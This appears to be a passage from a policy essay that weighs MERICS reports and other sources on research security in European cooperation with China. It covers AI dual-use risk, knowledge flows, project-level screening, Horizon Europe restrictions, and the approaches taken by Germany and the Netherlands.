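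The methods used in such a project are probably a greater risk than the images, since China has its own satellites. A European partner could contribute better ways of interpreting the images, and a program that finds the edge of a wetland may need only modest changes to find the edge of an airfield. However, climate scientists normally publish their methods, so the extra risk from cooperation comes from unpublished know-how, which none of the MERICS studies measures.

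### Does knowledge flow both ways?

All these cases would have to be judged differently if Europe were learning as much from China as it taught. In 2023 Arcesati and colleagues wrote that knowledge transfer with China had become "more of a two-way street", because China was a top player in AI research. At LIAMA, for example, France set out to teach, and the Chinese institute has since become one of the world's best-known centres for AI.

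The higher citation rates of joint papers are weaker support. Arcesati and colleagues take them as a sign that Chinese partners raise the impact of European work, but they also note that co-authored papers tend to be cited more whoever writes them, perhaps only because more people hear about them. English-language papers written only by authors in China were cited less than papers with German, Swiss or British authors, although many of these China-only papers were among the most cited. That fits a large research system of very uneven quality, from which Europe can learn a lot if it picks its partners well.

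Arcesati and colleagues cite a study of AI specialists in Germany, which found that as many as 70 percent of those with a Chinese bachelor's degree left Germany after their doctorate. Germany benefits from their research while they are there but loses much of their experience when they leave, though some may well go to the United States rather than back to China.

In June 2025, Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter described a far more one-sided exchange for companies. They concluded from three years of research and a conference with company representatives in Berlin that the Chinese state tries to ensure that more technology comes in than goes out. They compared foreign firms in China to air passengers. A firm with strategic technology well ahead of local rivals travels in "business class", with subsidies, cheap land and better patent protection. Once a Chinese competitor is good enough, the foreign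 firm moves to the "cargo hold", and Beijing may push it out altogether. This has already happened in high-speed rail and 5G equipment.

Technology faces more obstacles leaving China than entering it. Beijing has imposed or proposed controls on important electric vehicle technology, and it has told carmakers not to invest in EU countries that voted for tariffs on Chinese electric cars. European firms have taken research developed with European support to China, but Chinese firms rarely bring their core technology to the EU. Many European companies have also separated their Chinese branches from headquarters so each could survive if relations broke down. This protects the business but makes headquarters less likely to learn from the Chinese branch.

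The Chinese battery maker CATL has built a factory in Thuringia that can supply batteries for at least 200,000 electric cars a year. In the Germany chapter of *Fragmented Europe*, Wessling and Bartsch write that many Germans see the factory as a way to gain access to Chinese technology without moving to China, but that nobody has yet worked out how to make sure local firms and universities benefit from such investments.

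The two MERICS reports are compatible because they deal with different kinds of knowledge. Anyone can read a paper on computer vision, but a company can keep its battery-making methods secret and a government can forbid their export. The one-sidedness that Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter found in industry therefore does not show that university research is one-sided too. However, there are some signs of a similar problem in universities. German guidelines on working with China warn that the German side might not get access to data from a joint project.

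China's research has meanwhile become stronger. In their executive summary for MERICS, Wessling and Bartsch report that China overtook the United States in research spending in 2024 and leads in 66 of the 74 technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks. They also write that China "looks set to become a key player" in AI, which is too cautious, since it already is one. It is therefore more plausible than in 2023 that Europeans have something to learn from Chinese colleagues, though whether they learn it depends on the terms of each project.

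### What surveys of scientists and companies add

The most direct figures on two-way transfer come from a company survey that the German Chamber of Commerce in China published in December 2025. In it, 68 percent of firms favoured research collaboration with China, and 55 percent said that the benefit was mutual. Know-how had moved from the German parent company to China in 63 percent of cases and from China to Germany in 40 percent, which is still a substantial share. The respondents were German companies doing business in China. Firms that had left or stayed away out of caution would probably have given more negative answers.

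Wessling and Bartsch cite a survey of scientists by the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes. In the survey, 55 percent of respondents called scientific cooperation with China important or even essential for their research. They call the survey recent, but take the figure from an interview that the news service Table.Briefings published in October 2024, about a year and a half before their chapter. They do not state how many people responded, how Max Planck chose them or what it asked.

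These details could completely change what the result means. The 55 percent who consider China important to their work is a remarkably high share if Max Planck asked all its scientists, but rather low if it asked only those who already had Chinese partners. The figure also combines "important" with "essential", and a scientist who finds a partner useful would lose much less from a ban than one who cannot do the research without that partner. A safer number from the same interview is the more than 3,700 papers that Max Planck and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have published together. It at least shows that the cooperation is large, although Wessling and Bartsch do not give the period.

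A German Rectors' Conference database lists partnerships between 205 German universities and colleges and 338 Chinese institutions in 2025. A listed partnership may be a busy joint laboratory, a student exchange or an inactive agreement. The database also leaves out the informal ties between scientists that produced most of the joint AI papers.

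## MERICS's advice and the objections to it

MERICS wants Europe to keep working with Chinese scientists but to choose projects more carefully. Its advice has become more specific. In a podcast from MERICS (2019), its then director, Frank Pieke, said Europe had been somewhat naive about China's strategic approach to research and needed its own strategy. By 2026, MERICS researchers were calling for checks on individual projects.

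### From a common strategy to project checks

The 2021 papers start with Europe's lack of knowledge about China. *Sharpening Europe's approach to engagement with China on science, technology and innovation* (Arcesati, Hors and Schwaag Serger, 2021) describes how China systematically follows foreign research. Science diplomats at its embassies look out for breakthroughs, and a state institute compiles foreign patents and publications. European governments had much less information about Chinese science. Universities also told the researchers that official warnings about China often didn't help them judge when a partnership might go wrong.

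According to a summary of *Recalibrating the EU's research and innovation engagement with China*, MERICS advised EU countries to decide together where to restrict or monitor cooperation and where to seek it. It also advised them to gather more information from open sources, partly to check Chinese partners. For large projects, it recommended bringing in China experts and the intelligence services to avoid another failure like Galileo. MERICS rejected decoupling outright.

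MERICS wrote this advice for governments, and it would not have helped a German professor decide whether to respond to a particular researcher in China. But MERICS already warned that the decisions would have to be very fine-grained, because some climate research isn't beneficial and joint AI papers don't always threaten people's rights.

In their 2023 report on AI, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues gave European governments six options:

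1. Map European and Chinese strengths and weaknesses in AI, and use the results to set priorities for cooperation.
2. Invest in European laboratories and start-ups, and train and keep more AI specialists, including Chinese ones.
3. Set up a body in which officials, scientists and China experts advise researchers, for example on checking a Chinese laboratory.
4. Consider screening people who want to work in sensitive fields, but narrowly enough to avoid discrimination by nationality.
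5. Consider updating export controls, for example to cover some trained models and AI software built for particular uses.
6. Study whether to screen European investment in sensitive Chinese industries, starting with better data.

Most of these are suggestions to look into something, but other advice in the report is firmer. Arcesati and colleagues think governments should forbid cooperation where the risk is prohibitive. They also think European companies that run laboratories with Chinese partners involved in defence or surveillance should at least vet staff and students. They accept that some civilian research will reach the Chinese military or police, since preventing all leakage would mean ending cooperation.

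The 2026 comment by Junusova and Hmaidi goes further. Their argument has five steps:

1. China increasingly allocates research money according to strategic priorities, including military ones.
2. Most Chinese research organisations have ties to the military or the security services, and more and more of them hide these ties.
3. An institution-level check, which looks only at the partner, therefore cannot separate low-risk from high-risk cooperation.
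4. Europe needs project-level checks, which examine the technology as well as the partner.
5. Such checks will be expensive and unwelcome, but military-civil fusion is here to stay, and nothing else will keep European research from undermining European security.

The second step is the weakest because it treats all ties alike. A check that graded partners by the strength of their ties could still distinguish a university that the PLA runs from one that a defence agency helps to supervise. The argument does show that checking the partner is not enough, but its fourth step assumes that a reviewer can judge the risk from a project's description, which is often difficult.

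### A worked example

Suppose a German university receives two proposals from the same Seven Sons university. One is to train software to outline tumours in medical scans, and the other is to write software that keeps a moving vehicle in a drone's view.

| Type of check | Cancer images | Target tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Institution-level, refusing all the Seven Sons | Refuse | Refuse |
| Institution-level, refusing only bodies the military controls directly | Allow | Allow |
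| Project-level | Probably allow, with conditions | Refuse, or ask the export control office |

Only the project-level check treats the two proposals differently. The stricter institution-level check stops useful cancer research, and the looser one lets through software that could guide a weapon.

The cancer project would still leave some doubt. Software that outlines tumours works by detecting edges, textures and shapes, and an engineer can retrain much of it on aerial photographs. The reviewer therefore has to ask what the Chinese partner would gain beyond what it could read in a journal. The scans would be useless to a missile engineer, but unpublished code might help, as might the experience of a doctoral student who spends a year in Germany getting such software to work on blurred images. The university could share only code that it intends to publish, and ask which laboratory the student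 comes from and who is paying. Those conditions would reduce the risk, but the student could still use the same skills on something else later.

Medical research can also have military uses. In November 2021 Reuters reported that a Chinese professor at the University of Copenhagen had written a paper with a member of the Chinese military without telling the university. The research, done in a PLA laboratory, was about drugs to prevent brain damage at high altitude. MERICS points out that the Chinese military wants soldiers to perform better on the Tibetan plateau. A reviewer who looked only at the topic might well have approved the study. Checking the partner would have worked better, but only if the professor had disclosed the collaboration.

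### What the EU, the Netherlands and Germany have done

The European Commission published a toolkit for universities in 2022 and followed it in 2024 with recommendations that also gave national governments responsibility, as Laha explains in *Forschungsnation China*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats. The recommendations, which member states backed the same year, call for better risk management, more screening and closer cooperation between universities and authorities. Junusova and Hmaidi report that most countries have not made any of these measures legally binding.

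The Netherlands has a National Contact Point for Knowledge Security, which resembles the advisory body MERICS proposed in 2023. A front office takes questions from universities and tries to answer within days or weeks, because slow answers might lead scientists to stop asking or to stop working with China altogether. A back office consults the education, foreign and defence ministries and the intelligence service. The advice is not binding. According to Laha, universities trust the contact point with delicate cases because it belongs to an enterprise agency they already knew well. The contact point does not answer questions about individuals, which the government wants to cover in a separate screening law.

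The EU has binding rules for its own grants. Green members of the German parliament described them in questions that the federal government answered in March 2026 in *Forschungssicherheit und wissenschaftliche Kooperationen mit China*. Under the Horizon Europe work programme for 2026 and 2027, which the Commission adopted on 11 December 2025, Chinese institutions can as a rule no longer join research and innovation projects in health, civil security, digital technology, industry or space. They cannot join the more market-oriented "innovation actions" in those fields at all. Universities under China's industry ministry, which include the Seven Sons, can no longer take part in any of the programme. The rules apply only to new calls, so existing projects can continue.

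Junusova and Hmaidi write instead that the Commission excluded Chinese research organisations from direct funding in February 2026. The December date is better supported, because the members of parliament identify the decision and the government, which had voted for the work programme, did not correct them. For most Chinese institutions, the exclusion also covers only parts of the programme. Where it applies, it is stricter than a loss of funding, because it stops them from taking part even at their own expense. This matters because the Chinese government already pays for most Chinese partners in EU projects.

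Horizon Europe now relies mainly on checks on the institution and the broad research field, which Junusova and Hmaidi consider inadequate on their own. Both invented proposals would fail because the partner is one of the Seven Sons. The cancer project would normally fail even with an ordinary Chinese university, because it is health research.

Germany supported these limits in Brussels, but the federal government told parliament that it would not simply apply them to national grants and would judge each case by its risk. Its criteria include the partner, the topic, possible military uses, the people involved and the source of the money. This is close to a project-level check, but German institutions remain responsible for their own partnerships. A partner's military status does not rule out all contact either, as the defence ministry funds a yearly exchange between staff from two Bundeswehr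 academic institutions and China's National Defence University.

| Measure | Binding? | Result for the invented cancer project |
|---|---|---|
| EU recommendations, 2024 | No | The university decides |
| Dutch contact point | No | A Dutch university could get advice, then decide |
| Horizon Europe, 2026–27 | Yes, for EU grants | Not eligible |
| German framework, December 2025 | No binding rule by March 2026 | The university decides; a federal funder would weigh the risk |

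MERICS has published two different accounts of Germany's progress. Junusova and Hmaidi write that it has "done little", whereas Wessling and Bartsch report that the government agreed a framework for research security at the end of 2025 and plans a national platform. Both are right. The government agreed the framework in December and had also done a good deal to raise awareness. Since 2020 the research ministry has held more than 80 events on working with China, reaching over 6,000 people from universities and other research organisations. But in late March the government was still designing the platform and could not say what it would cost, and Germany had no binding rules.

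The German government has no central figures on German-Chinese cooperation in sensitive fields, or even a complete list of the projects it funds that have possible military uses. Any system of project-level checks would first have to identify the relevant projects.

### Freedom of science and lost access

Many German scientists are reluctant to accept more control. Wessling and Bartsch write that a considerable part of the scientific community insists on scientific freedom. Many respondents in the Max Planck survey valued their work with China.

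The fullest version of this objection comes from WIKOOP-INFRA, a project on research cooperation led by DESY, a particle accelerator centre in Hamburg. The research ministry, which also funds some of MERICS's work, paid for the project. WIKOOP-INFRA's *Responsible Cooperation* (2024) accepts that German scientists should not help build up the Chinese military or assist repression. But it opposes plans for authorities to restrict cooperation because of abstract dangers, broad fields of technology or crude ratings of whole universities. It argues that the scientists involved know far more about the work. It wants research organisations to warn officials, as well as think tanks that are remote from science and engineering, about the risks of such plans. It does not name MERICS.

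WIKOOP-INFRA also argues that limiting cooperation at this stage would cut Germany off from knowledge it might otherwise gain, because fields such as AI are developing in many directions at once and experts disagree about how strong China is in them. It therefore recommends that universities protect a few clearly defined "crown jewels", meaning projects and data close to a strategic application, and keep everything else open in principle.

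MERICS agrees with much of this. Arcesati and colleagues warned in 2023 that cutting ties would do grave harm, and gave drug discovery and early cancer detection as examples of what Europe could lose. WIKOOP-INFRA objects to rating whole universities, and Junusova and Hmaidi similarly argue for looking at projects.

The main disagreement is over who should decide whether research goes ahead. Junusova and Hmaidi compare project-level checks to investment screening, in which a government can block a deal, but they do not say whether a university or an authority should make the final decision on research. WIKOOP-INFRA would leave most of the responsibility with scientists and their institutions. Scientists are better placed to judge whether an algorithm could be adapted to follow a vehicle, but they are much less likely to know that a Chinese laboratory also works for the police, particularly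 if it hides the connection. This favours a system in which scientists assess the technology and a public office supplies information about the partner, as the Dutch contact point does.

Junusova and Hmaidi describe a trade-off between freedom of science and research security, which is more candid than the German government's position that the two do not conflict. In many cases advice will be enough, but refusing a project limits the freedom of the scientist who proposed it.

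The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) is less critical of controls. Its *Academic cooperation with China* (2024) advises universities to always consider "the risk of not participating", since working with China can give them access to some of the world's leading research. It also recommends that they keep a central register of visiting researchers, limit access to sensitive data and check partners beyond what export law requires. These precautions are sensible, and universities could take them without waiting for the federal government.

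### Discrimination and cost

Screening people could do more harm than screening projects. In 2022 Germany had 7,208 doctoral students from China, 15 percent of its international doctoral students. The DAAD says universities should respond decisively when Chinese students suffer discrimination. Laha points to the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against technology theft that considerably harmed researchers with Chinese roots.

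Arcesati and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for narrow screening and no blanket bans on institutions that do a lot of civilian research. But they also suggest that governments consider refusing clearance for certain AI subjects to students from universities "linked to" the military, the police or the intelligence service. That phrase would cover the Seven Sons, although they also do civilian research. A government that applied it to all their students could turn away many with no connection to defence work. The proposal would therefore be fair only if the list of subjects were very short or the authorities looked at what each applicant had done. In the Netherlands, the Royal Academy of Arts and Sciences opposes the planned screening law because it thinks the contact point already works well.

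Junusova and Hmaidi concede that project-level checks have a cost but do not estimate it. Researchers in Germany and China published an average of about 750 joint AI papers a year from 2017 to 2022. Several papers can come from one project, so universities might have had to examine a few hundred AI projects a year, plus those in every other sensitive field. A large technical university could hire specialists for this, but a small college probably could not. The DAAD suggests that universities share expertise. Laha proposes including the cost of checks in the budgets of risky projects and partly exempting universities that receive little funding.

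### Is self-regulation too weak?

Laha, who co-wrote the 2023 MERICS study of China's innovation chain, thinks Germany leaves too much to individual institutions. He describes the result as a patchwork, with strict checks in some places and unfinished ones in others. For example, universities have dealt differently with the China Scholarship Council, which pays for Chinese researchers to go abroad. In 2023 journalists reported that under some of its contracts, scholars could be fined for acting against the interests of the party-state. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg suspended its programme with the council, while the Free University of Berlin chose to rewrite the contracts.

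Laha wants a federal contact point with expertise on China and access to information from the intelligence services and ministries. He thinks the research ministry is a poor home for it because it should be kept at a distance from politics. An organisation that promotes exchange, such as the DAAD, might have a conflict of interest. One alternative is a new association run by its member research organisations. Unlike the Dutch office, the contact point should be able to give information about individuals, because otherwise that might be done under a screening law.

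This would only partly fix the weakness he describes, because scientists would still decide whether to ask. A scientist who sees no problem will not contact the office, just as many never contact the export control authority. To address this, Laha proposes that funders pay only when a university has a system of checks and uses it. That would cover far more projects, though not those with Chinese funding or no grant. MERICS proposed a similar advisory body in 2023, and Junusova and Hmaidi compare the Dutch contact point favourably with Germany's record. Neither they nor Laha explains how to catch a risky project that nobody reports.

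### Protecting people who study China

MERICS's latest guidance uses "research security" in another sense. It is for scholars of China and their institutions, whereas the earlier advice dealt mainly with what scientists and engineers might pass on to Chinese partners. Jessica Batke of the online magazine ChinaFile and Katja Drinhausen and Daria Impiombato of MERICS published the guidance, *Secure Research on and in China*, on 28 October 2026. According to ChinaFile, it grew out of a workshop in Berlin in June, where academics, journalists and people from industry and think tanks discussed how to study China responsibly and safely.

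The risks to such scholars have grown. The DAAD warns that China's 2021 data protection law and 2023 anti-espionage law have left foreign academics unsure of their rights. In March 2026 the German research ministry was still negotiating with its Chinese counterpart over conditions for German scientists in China.

The two kinds of security can conflict. A university needs a record of who is working with whom in order to check its partnerships, but a scholar who interviews critics of the Chinese government may need to keep their names out of any such record.
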